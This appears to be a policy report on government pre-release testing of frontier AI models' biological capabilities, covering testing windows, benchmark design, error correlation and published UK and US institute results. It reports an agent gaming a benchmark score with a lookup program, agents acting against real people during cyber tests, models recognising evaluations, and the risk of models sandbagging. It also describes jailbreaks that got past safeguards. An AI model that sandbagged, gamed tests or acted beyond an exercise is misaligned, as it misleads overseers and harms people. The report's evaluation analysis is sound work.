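The institute saves time by writing the experiments, scoring rules and draft report before a model arrives, and senior researchers and outside advisers can review them. Staff also decide how to analyse the results before they see any. But they can't look for the prompts and tools that bring out the model's full ability until it arrives, and if the testing window is short, they may run out of time before finding them.

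The table follows a hypothetical model through a 30-day window. The 30 days come from the executive order, and the stage lengths come from UK AISI's estimates. No institute has published a schedule like this one.

| Day | Institute | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Writes the tests, scoring rules and a draft report | Finishes the main part of training |
| 1 | Receives a helpful-only version and checks that its tools work with it | Explains what its own tests found |
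| 2–5 | Runs exams and agent tasks, and finds that troubleshooting scores have jumped | Continues training |
| 6–17 | Tries better prompts and has specialists examine the jump | Sends a newer version on day 14 |
| 18–20 | Repeats the automated tests on the newer version | Sends a version with safeguards on day 20 |
| 21–26 | Starts full expert red-teaming and a safeguard test, but has time to finish neither | Prepares the release |
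| 27–29 | Checks its results and reports to the developer | Writes the system card |
| 30 | Continues, if the developer allows it | Releases the model to trusted partners |
| 90 or later | Could finish an uplift trial | May already be training the next model |

By day 30 the institute can report the automated scores and what the specialists thought of the jump in them. It cannot say much about whether the safeguards would hold, or whether the model would help a beginner do better in a laboratory. If the scores had not jumped, the work might have ended within the first week. The time limit therefore causes the most trouble for the models that most need testing.

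Testers also lose time through their own mistakes. During the July cyber tests, some AI agents took action against real people outside the exercise. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and resumed most of the work around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Even if Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, AISI probably could not have run those tests on it. The pause applied to cyber work, so biological testing could have gone ahead.

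A longer window would help, but developers compete to release first and lose sales while a finished model waits. Part of the industry wanted a 14-day window for that reason. An institute can avoid some of this conflict by starting tests while the model is still in training.

### When the tested version is not the released one

UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions close enough to the final one to stand in for it. This could add weeks of testing without delaying a release. But how similar a proxy must be to the final model is an open scientific question, according to AISI.

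A late change to a model can make a noticeable difference. One of UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks has 32 stages and takes a human expert about 20 hours. *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*, an unsigned news summary from TokenFeed, reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. The gap could be luck, since with so few attempts two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial plant that no earlier model had, which makes a real improvement more likely.

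A change to a model can make an earlier test result out of date, depending on what the institute measured. Further training can raise a model's ability, so an early capability test may understate the final risk. A new filter does not change the underlying model's abilities, so only the safeguard test needs repeating. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so a capability test on Mythos also applies to Fable, the public version.

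An institute could check an early result by repeating its quick tests on the final version. Suppose the early version scored 62% on a 200-question biology exam and the final one scores 64%. That difference is well within the margin of error, so the earlier sessions with specialists probably still apply. If the final version scores 75%, the institute should treat those sessions as out of date and repeat at least some of them. This takes a few days, and the institute can do it before launch only if the developer sends the final version in time, which the public terms do not require.

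Testing before release may miss some behaviour, however long it lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic saw the model's most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring its use inside the company. The institute, a think tank, concludes that gradual release, monitoring and repeated approval should matter more than a single test beforehand. The paper is about AI systems that escape control, but the point also applies to biology, because an attacker might work with a model for months and learn from failed attempts, which a specialist cannot reproduce in two days.

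### How much is withdrawable access worth?

Critics of the voluntary system can point to Mythos 5.1. UK AISI lost access to this important model, though as far as the public record shows it had done nothing to cause the loss. It had no legal way to regain access and could not make a credible threat, since the most it could do was say publicly that the company had stopped cooperating. British testers need the developer's consent and, at least in September, also needed Washington's.

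The system also works only with companies that care what the government thinks. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a person familiar with the discussions, who said that the American framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that China does not care about that. Both institutes can test Chinese models without permission once the weights are public, but by then anyone can download them.

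Defenders can reply that companies have continued to take part in testing. UK AISI tested dozens of systems before the Mythos 5.1 dispute, and Anthropic and OpenAI appear in its December study. Even the European Union, which has legal powers over general-purpose models, reached an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

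They can also argue that goodwill brings things that would be hard to compel by law. UK AISI's list of what it needs includes a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, permission to train the model further, the developer's own test results and regular conversations with the engineers who know the model best. A law could require the first few items, but it would be much harder to make an engineer mention, for example, an unusual way of asking questions that doubles the model's score.

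The need for cooperation is a good argument for keeping relations friendly, but a weaker one against legal powers. Tax inspectors and company accountants often cooperate closely, even though the inspectors can demand to see the accounts. A legal minimum, such as a set number of days with the final version of a model, would not stop a company from offering more. It might make some companies more guarded, but nobody can yet say how many, because neither Britain nor the United States has tried it.

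The uncertainty matters less if a government wants to know where AI is heading. It can miss one model in dozens and still see the trend, especially if it tests the next version two months later. But tests of Mythos 5 and 5.2 don't show whether Mythos 5.1 was safe.

The public also learned about the gap largely by accident, when people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times and the story spread about a week after the launch. NIST's announcement gave only the total number of evaluations CAISI had completed by May, which was more than 40. Either institute could publish a list of the models it has tested before release, with the version and number of days for each, without revealing any biology questions.

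## Whose biology tests are used, and how much does a second test add?

A government institute can test a model's biological capabilities with the developer's own questions, a public question set, a specialist group's tests, or questions written by officials. The choice affects how much the government's result adds to the developer's, because a second test helps mainly by catching what the first one missed. In 2024 the US institute relied on a public set, parts of which AI companies also run. In October 2026 UK AISI published a new test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

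### Where the questions come from

Developers design some of their biology tests around their own capability thresholds. A government could check the figures behind a release decision by rerunning those tests, but neither the US test of 2024 nor the British test of 2026 used a developer's questions.

Public benchmarks are question sets that anyone can run. The US institute used LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI for science. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists four parts of LAB-Bench among the tests AI companies use in their own biological evaluations. The US institute used those four and one more.

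Public question sets also become less useful over time. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. It found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer give useful information about frontier models. Recent gains have come mostly on the hardest tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. If two testers both rely on uninformative questions, their results will agree, but they will learn very little.

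Specialist groups write some of the harder tests. SecureBio's virology test covers problems that come up in laboratory work and is meant to exclude questions that can be answered by searching online. According to Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-fields. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude went from below world-class virologists on this test to comfortably above them within a year. That result is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

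*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe 2026) reports that all the frontier labs cite SecureBio's tests in their model cards or risk frameworks. SecureBio also tests models itself. In April 2026 it had eight days with a pre-release model whose biological content filter was off. The model beat every human expert score on the knowledge tests, and its results on agent tasks were strong but less conclusive. A government that ran SecureBio's virology test would be using a test written independently of the developer, but the developer would probably have run the same questions already.

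Questions that a government writes or commissions, some of them classified, are the least likely to overlap with a developer's. AISI said that in its early tests of this kind, specialists wrote marking guides for open-ended questions, a language model marked the answers, and staff calibrated the model's marks against those of human experts. But outsiders cannot check classified questions, so only people with clearance can notice a wrong answer key.

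### The two joint reports of 2024

In autumn 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both models are far behind today's, so the results are out of date, but the reports describe the American biology test in detail.

Each institute ran its own tests and discussed methods and findings with the other. Before the full run, staff tried the tests on a practice set of tasks, read the transcripts for technical problems, and adjusted the prompts and software. The institutes gave the developer their initial findings before each release and published the reports a few weeks afterwards.

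Only the US institute published biology results. Both reports state that UK AISI was not publishing its findings in this area "at this time", so readers cannot tell who wrote UK AISI's questions. For its hacking tests, UK AISI did disclose that 15 of the 47 challenges came from a public competition and that its own and outside experts had developed the other 32 privately. It could have described the origin of its biology questions in the same way without revealing any of them.

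In the American part of the Claude test, US AISI ran five of LAB-Bench's eight parts, which contain 1,166 of its 1,967 multiple-choice questions (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). LAB-Bench already included a human baseline, the scores of people with PhD-level expertise on the same questions. The experts could decline to answer but the models had to choose, so US AISI gave the experts the average score of a random guess for each question they had skipped, which is a quarter of a mark for a question with four options.

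US AISI and UK AISI (2024) repeated the five parts for o1. The reports show the scores in charts and describe in words how they compare with the experts' scores. The table summarises these comparisons.

| Part of LAB-Bench | Type of task | Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA | Interpreting DNA and protein sequences, with software | 600 | Slightly better | Weaker, but approaching them |
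| TableQA | Reading tables in biology papers | 244 | Similar | Similar |
| FigQA | Reading figures in biology papers | 181 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| ProtocolQA | Understanding and troubleshooting laboratory protocols | 108 | Significantly weaker | Weaker |
| CloningScenarios | Planning multi-step molecular biology, with software | 33 | Significantly weaker | Weaker on one try, similar with 20 tries |

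How the institute ran the questions changed some of the conclusions. Claude scored significantly below the experts on the sequence questions when it had no software tools, and slightly above them when it did. The experts had used software too, so the result with tools was the fairer comparison. The institute also ran the 33 cloning questions 20 times on o1 and scored its most common answer to each. By that measure o1 matched the experts, although it fell short on a single try. The institute did not do this for the 600 sequence questions because of the cost.

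The 33-question result is also much less certain. If a model gets about half of the questions right, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about nine percentage points with 33 questions and about two with 600.

The institute also checked whether the multiple-choice format was helping the models. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options, and scores generally fell. Some of the fall came from the automatic marker, which gave no credit for wrong answers that were off by only one, as many of o1's were. The original format probably overstated what the models could do, though the strict marking probably understated it on the rewritten questions.

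In both reports, the institutes wrote that the findings do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate for release. They tested early versions, and the o1 version had trouble using tools, which may explain why it did worse than the older Claude model on the sequence questions. They also expected that users with more time would find better techniques.

The choice of questions was a larger limitation. LAB-Bench tests ordinary research skills, and the Claude report acknowledges that the American test did not cover knowledge of biological weapons. After testing o1, the US institute was still unsure how the model's biological ability might translate into real-world risk and wanted laboratory uplift trials to find out.

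US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping on biology, so the test did draw on government knowledge. But the questions and the human baseline were public, and the reports set no pass mark. Outsiders gained a comparison of several companies' models by a tester that none of the companies had hired, though the tests included few questions that a developer could not have asked its own model.

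### ReproBAIT, a test from outside the companies

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is a newer kind of test from researchers at UK AISI and SecureBio. It tests whether an AI agent that writes code can rebuild a specialised biological AI tool, such as a model that designs proteins or other molecules, from a published description. Some developers withhold the code for these tools, either to protect sales or because the tool could help someone do harm. Withholding the code gives less protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper about it.

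The team chose two open-source tools and one closed-source tool, which differed in complexity. Each agent received the training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper. It had 12 hours with one graphics processor and no internet access. Separate software scored the finished tool on data the agent had not seen and compared it with the original. Four models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T) made three attempts at each tool with each amount of information, for a total of 72 attempts.

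The agents closely matched the simplest tool, which was the closed-source one. On the tool of middling complexity, Claude Opus 5 reached 112.5% of the original's score. The paper attributes the excess to the agent working towards one particular score, and does not claim that it built a better tool. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. An attempt cost between about $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool.

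Results on the most complex tool also showed how a score can mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% on it, but when the team examined the outputs, they found that the agent had built a program to look up and return known structures instead of training a working model. Between 86% and 98% of its outputs were near-copies. The team counted these attempts as failures, though a tester who received only the score would have recorded them as successes.

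Three tools are too few for general conclusions, and the models may have seen the two open-source tools in training. A language model that screened the transcripts found clear or suggestive signs of recall in 24 of the 72 attempts, 17 of them on the tool of medium complexity. The 12-hour limit may explain the failures on the most complex tool, because that tool's official training code also failed when the team ran it under the same limit.

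ReproBAIT measures a skill that could matter for misuse, but it doesn't measure misuse itself. It also provides little evidence about the strongest models. The team tried to include Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model refused the task. An institute with a helpful-only version could have avoided the refusals. ReproBAIT's team was independent but lacked the access that makes government testing distinctive.

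### How much does a second test reduce the risk?

A simple calculation shows why the origin of a test matters. The figures are invented, because nobody has published reliable ones.

Suppose a developer and a government each test a model, and each test misses 30% of dangerous models. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that both tests miss a dangerous model is 30% of 30%, or 9%. If the government runs the developer's test in the same way, it will miss the same models, and the chance is still 30%. Most real pairs of tests should fall in between.

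Let *m* be the chance that each test misses a dangerous model. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the tests always fail together. The chance *b* that both tests miss is:

b = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With *m* at 0.3, this gives 0.09 + 0.21 × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore puts the chance at 19.5%.

A reader mostly wants to know how likely a model is to be dangerous after it has passed both tests. That depends on *p*, the chance that it was dangerous to begin with. If safe models always pass, the answer is:

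remaining risk = (p × b) ÷ (p × b + 1 − p)

The table uses a *p* of 20%, so 200 out of 1,000 models would be dangerous. The developer's test alone would catch 140 of them and miss 60.

| Correlation between errors | Chance that both tests miss | Dangerous models that pass both, out of 200 | Chance that a model that passed both is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 9% | 18 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 39 | 4.6% |
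| 1 (identical) | 30% | 60 | 7.0% |

The remaining risk after the developer's test alone is 7.0%. An identical government test does not reduce this risk, while an unrelated one cuts it by about two-thirds. If the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the government's test catches only 21 of the 60 dangerous models that the developer's test missed. This is 35%, compared with the 70% it would catch if it came first.

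A weak test can therefore be worth running if its errors differ from the developer's. Suppose the government's test misses 60% of dangerous models, but its errors are unrelated to those of the developer's test. Then 18% of dangerous models would get past both tests, slightly fewer than the 19.5% that would get past both if the government used a stronger test whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's.

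Using separate tests also produces more false alarms, which the calculation leaves out. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models, two identical tests still flag 10%, but with two unrelated tests, 19% are flagged by at least one. When the results conflict, someone must decide which to believe, perhaps a week before a launch.

Two tests can be highly correlated even if different teams wrote them. The teams may write different questions but test the same flawed early version of a model, or both may fail to find the prompts that bring out its full ability. Both may also assume that a model's exam score shows how dangerous it is. Each shared weakness raises the correlation, which nobody has measured for the tests that governments and developers use.

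### Why run the same test twice?

A government still has good reasons to repeat a developer's test, such as checking the score the developer reported. AISI lists independent verification of companies' claims among the main benefits of outside testing, and repeating a test is the most direct way to verify its score.

Suppose a developer reports 48% on a 150-question biology exam and the institute gets 66% on the same questions. The gap is too big to be chance and the questions cannot be the cause, so the institute can look for the reason in the prompts, tools, marking or model version. If it had used its own exam and got 66%, nobody would know whether the developer had made a mistake or the institute's questions were easier.

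The American results on sequence questions show that this can matter. Adding ordinary software moved Claude from below the experts to slightly above them. A developer that ran the same questions without tools would have reported the lower result in good faith, and a government rerun with tools would have shown that it was too low. In the calculation, these two tests would have the same questions but not identical errors.

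Shared tests also make models comparable. The US institute could compare o1 with Claude because both had answered the same questions, and it could compare both with human experts because LAB-Bench already included experts' results. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that the British and American institutes do not use standardised tests, according to Raconteur, a business magazine. If one institute's result is worrying and the other's is reassuring, a developer cannot easily tell whether the institutes disagree about the model or measured different things.

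Cost also matters, especially for the American centre, which has a small budget. A new test needs specialists to write good biology questions and people to answer them before anyone can interpret the scores. With a public question set, much of that work is already done.

These arguments support rerunning a developer's test as a check, which is usually quick and inexpensive for an automated exam, but they do not justify running only that test. AISI's early policy was to concentrate on areas where government expertise adds something and to avoid duplicating work done elsewhere. It would be sensible to spend a day or two repeating the developer's exam and the rest of the testing window on tests the developer has not run.

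### Do any of these tests measure real danger?

Even a separate, well-made exam is a weaker guide to danger than an uplift trial, and the best-known recent uplift trial was not a government test.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes the design of the trial, which Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Active Site, a research group, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave some of them AI models from mid-2025 and the others only the internet. Participants had eight weeks to complete hands-on tasks modelled on virology work. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups.

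That result does not show that the models were useless. On one task, 12 of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, about 16%. If the other group's rate was similar, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 12 percentage points either way. The trial could easily have missed an uplift of five points on a task like that.

It also provides little evidence about newer models. Some people thought the AI group had not done better because it lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, while others thought the models were too weak. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND, examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to investigate the cause.

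The task that 12 people had completed began with planning, which could be done on a computer, and ended with hands-on work. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting the planning right, so the hands-on work seemed to have stopped most of them. But a closer look at the notebooks showed that many of the 56 had used the wrong materials or method in the laboratory. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

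Bad advice from the models had caused some of the planning errors. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, and concluded that a new trial might find more uplift. However, the 41% figure is an upper estimate, and the 29 people with a workable plan may have been more capable than the rest. Measuring how much the newer models help would require repeating the trial.

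Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. They also work at SecureBio, so their article does not independently confirm the reanalysis. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* points in a similar direction, reporting that UK AISI's own studies of novices found more uplift.

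*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is mostly about what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, draws on hundreds of papers, including work by UK AISI, CAISI, SecureBio and the frontier developers. The gap between test scores and real-world risk is therefore not limited to tests that companies write for their own models.

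Unlike exams, laboratory trials include the user, but neither can measure how many people would attempt an attack. Estimating that is a job for the police and intelligence agencies.

The missing user also affects the calculation above, because two biology exams by different authors can give the same wrong result for the same reason. An exam and a laboratory trial have less in common, so a government that wants to reduce the remaining risk would probably learn more from a trial than from a second exam. But the laboratory phase of the 2025 trial alone lasted eight weeks, longer than any known testing window before a release.

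### Models that recognise a test

Two tests could also fail together if the model recognises both as tests. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which summarises the institute's December monitoring study, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The 96% figure is about alignment evaluations, which test how a model behaves, for example whether it breaks rules when it thinks nobody is watching. It does not show that the model recognised biology exams or changed its answers in them. Recognition also affects biology exam results less, because a model that knows it is sitting an exam will usually still try to answer correctly.

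A model that deliberately gave wrong answers to seem less capable would undermine biology tests. AISI raised a version of this concern in its early account of testing, noting that AI systems might in future be "manipulated to fail specific evaluation tasks". If a model did this on every biology test, its scores would be misleadingly low no matter who wrote the questions. An institute that can train the model further could look for this by giving it a little extra training on similar questions. A model that was already holding back correct answers might then improve suspiciously fast.

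## What have governments published, and what do they keep back?

Governments have run many more tests than they have reported. UK AISI mostly publishes biology results combined across models that it does not name. CAISI names the models it writes about, but its only published biology scores for unreleased American models date from 2024. Officials did not state in any of these publications whether a model had crossed a developer's capability threshold.

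### The British results

UK AISI published its first biology results in May 2024. Its staff had asked five language models already in public use more than 600 privately written chemistry and biology questions. The questions covered basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some imitated beginners' questions, which often contain a misconception that the model has to notice, and others imitated specialists' questions about niche problems. People with PhDs or relevant work experience answered the same kinds of question, with web search and up to an hour for each.

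AISI called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Most did about as well as the experts, though Green was marginally weaker and Yellow gave more incomplete answers. Purple beat the experts on advanced questions about research ideas. When asked to write code for laboratory robots, models sometimes invented functions that do not exist.

The human comparison used few experts for some topics, with two per question in basic biology and three in chemistry and automation. A language model marked the answers. It rarely passed an answer that human markers had failed (less than 1% of the time), but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 between the humans. Yellow's poor result depended on partly correct answers, so it is the least certain of the five.

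AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model, but it identified the models to the public only by colour. The institute added that its work gave no assurance that a model was "safe" or "unsafe".

UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same month, disclosed that the institute had also tested a frontier model before its release. The report did not name the model or give results, though the institute's chair promised to share more about pre-deployment testing "in due course". The joint reports with the American institute later that year named the models tested but left out the British biology findings.

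The fullest British account is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems. For biology, it compares the best models at each date with human experts.

| Type of task | Experts' score | Best models by late 2025 | First model to beat the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions (more than 280) | 38% | Up to 60% better than the experts, or about 61% | Early 2024 |
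| Written advice on failed biology experiments | 44% | Almost 90% better, or about 83% | Mid-2024 |
| Advice based on pictures (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Better than the experts on two of the three | Spring 2025 |

The institute reported the gains as ratios, which are easy to misread. A model that is "60% better" than experts who score 38% still gets about four questions in ten wrong. The expert baseline also mixed PhD holders with "equivalent professionals". The institute's example of the latter is someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know little about why an experiment failed.

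AISI also asked models to write step-by-step plans for laboratory procedures and marked the plans out of ten. A mark below five meant the plan lacked something essential. Models first wrote workable plans in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. Models were weaker at a design task that required several steps on a computer. They could find the right data online, and the best scored 100% on the easy version of that step, but they struggled to finish the whole design.

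In one study, people without scientific training tried to write a plan for a virology procedure. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one compared with those who had only the internet. The institute's confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, which makes chance an unlikely explanation if it is a 95% interval. But the odds ratio alone does not show how much the success rate rose, and the report gives neither group's rate. If 2% of the internet group succeeded, about 9% of the model group did. If 20% of the internet group succeeded, about 54% of the model group did.

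The other finding is that novices in AISI's own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not give the success rate of novices without a model. Heavier users may also have been more careful or more determined, so the link doesn't prove that the model made the difference. By contrast, the American trial of 153 novices, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant difference overall. Readers would need the design of the British studies to work out why the results differ. AISI said it aims to publish more of this work.

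The report also covers safeguards. For each of two models released six months apart, testers looked for a single trick that would reliably get it to answer requests for help with biological misuse. This took ten minutes on the older model, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours on the newer one, using a new method. The attacks worked 98% and 89% of the time, respectively. AISI calls the models Model A and Model B.

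This anonymity is deliberate. AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare specific models or developers. Its capability charts plot results by model release date, so readers may be able to guess some of the names, but such guesses are not useful as evidence about a particular product.

AISI says its biology team assesses models "relative to labs' own risk thresholds", the same judgment that Anthropic makes about CB-1 and CB-2. This kind of test would be more useful to the public, but the Trends Report contains no results from it.

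The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives trust, transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing. According to the factsheet, AISI's findings also feed into its regular contact with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. These groups may therefore see details that the public does not.

UK AISI is more open about hacking than about biology. In 2026 it published cyber results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro by name, as it had earlier for Claude Mythos Preview. ReproBAIT, its October paper with SecureBio, also names the four models it tested, but that was a research test on models with their refusals in place.

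### The American results

CAISI, by contrast, names the models it assesses and publishes their scores. But on NIST's list of the centre's publications, all the model assessments after the joint report on OpenAI's o1 cover Chinese models.

Few of the published evaluations deal with biology. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* summarises the first, from 2025, as a comparison of performance, cost, security and adoption across 19 benchmarks. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hacking, software, mathematics, general science and political censorship. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, included two science exams that mix biology with physics and chemistry. DeepSeek's model scored 90% on one of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. There is no separate biology score, and such exams are not meant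 to measure how much a model could help with weapons.

The exception is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai is a Chinese developer, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model that anyone could download when it came out in June. CAISI asked it a private set of sensitive biology questions, with and without publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models. The tricks often made its answers less detailed.

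CAISI measured detail by counting how many of the expected keywords each answer contained. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so a fluent but wrong answer would count against the safeguards as much as a useful one. The American models also had an advantage because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra filters on. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, since someone who downloads that model would run it without any. CAISI published the number of hacking questions it used, 30, but not the number of biology questions.

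The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a starker result from a private test, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. In CAISI's hacking tests, the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of the long practical tasks. It may likewise refuse an alarming biology question but carry out a biology task that looks like ordinary research. Because CAISI described its method, readers can at least see that its test and SaferAI's may have measured different things.

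| Publication | Biology content | How it identifies the models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, May 2024 | Over 600 chemistry and biology questions, with experts for comparison | Five, by colour |
| US AISI and UK AISI, late 2024 | Ordinary research skills, American results only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, by name |
| AISI, December 2025 | Questions, laboratory plans, troubleshooting, novices, safeguards | More than 30 systems, mostly combined |
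| CAISI, December 2025 | Part of general science exams | Kimi K2 Thinking, by name |
| CAISI (2026), May | Part of general science exams | DeepSeek V4 Pro, by name |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Refusal of sensitive questions | GLM-5.2, by name |

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published separate biology scores for only two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If ten of those evaluations had included biology, at least eight of the biology results would be unpublished. The true number could be higher or lower.

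Some of the missing results probably exist as internal documents. The centre, now called CAISI, has a chemistry and biology team that evaluates AI models to understand their effect on national security. Another team works with developers on pre-deployment tests and writes "reports, briefings, and memos" for people in the US government.

The two institutes can publish quickly when they want to. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and a week later the institutes published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers only hacking, and includes scores, comparisons with other models and a warning that the results are preliminary.

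### What reaches the public through a company

The public usually learns of a government's finding about an American frontier model through the company that developed it. The institute gives its results to the developer, which weighs them with its own, decides on the release and writes the system card. The developer also chooses whether the card mentions the government's test, how much of it to describe and whether to include any disagreement. Unless the institute also publishes something, readers cannot compare the developer's summary with the institute's findings.

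Anthropic says in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card that it ran most of the evaluations itself. It also uses outside evaluators, gives some of them the model without its safety training, and considers their input when judging risk and deciding on launch. The card's summary cites one outside tester, the non-profit METR, whose findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. It cites no outside tester for the judgment on biological weapons. The summary for the previous model, Mythos 5, also cites outside testing for AI research but not for biological weapons, although Anthropic had more doubt about biology than about AI research.

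The card names private organisations that helped Anthropic build or run the biology tests. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long virology tasks, Dyno Therapeutics worked on two sequence-design tests, and Frontier Design Group ran an exercise with teams of biologists. No government institute appears in the card's account of the tests run by people.

### Could a reader check the verdict on Mythos 5.1?

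Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing world-leading specialists in developing a new weapon. The uncertainty comes partly from the small number of people involved.

Experts worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the other gave it 0. Anthropic noted that no expert had yet given this or any other model a 4.

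The exercise with biologists was less reassuring. Five people with PhD-level training, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists with the model had largely closed the gap in this exercise, but thought some gap remained because specialists could still spot technical problems that the model missed.

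The automated tests did little to settle whether the model reaches CB-2. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and 0.58 on SecureBio's virology test, where experts average 0.22. These tests concern known weapons, and Anthropic already treats the model as dangerous in that respect. The case for keeping it below CB-2 therefore rests heavily on long sessions in which people noticed, among other things, that it had few original ideas, presented guessed figures with confidence, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

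Participants in these sessions generally used an earlier version of the model without the safety training. That version refused or did worse than expected on a small share of biology tasks. Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusion. A government team with the same version could have checked this by giving it a little extra training.

Little outside evidence on this verdict is public. UK AISI did not get the model before its release. American organisations did, but NIST's list of the centre's publications has no report on it. The Trends Report came out nine months earlier and does not single out models. METR's work was on AI research. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examined how transparent and verifiable the previous card was, but Simula did not test the model. The verdict may well be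 right, but the public evidence for it comes from Anthropic and organisations that Anthropic chose.

### The reasons for silence

Some of the material would be dangerous to publish, because a good set of biology questions shows which steps experts think an attacker would find hard. AISI withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and few people argue that it should publish them.

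Withholding scores is harder to justify. A named score might direct an attacker to the most helpful model, which is a fair worry, but developers already publish such scores, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. CAISI also reported publicly that GLM-5.2 answers sensitive biology questions more readily than American models, even though nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If that was acceptable, it is hard to see why a score for a well-guarded American model would be too dangerous to publish. Governments have a better reason to keep back a newly found way around a company's safeguards until the company has fixed the problem, and a few weeks would often be enough.

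Testers also keep questions secret so that models cannot train on them. CAISI, for example, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests that included some non-public ones, and its report put the model about eight months behind American models. DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months. The choice of tests could explain part of the difference, but so could the model having already seen the public questions.

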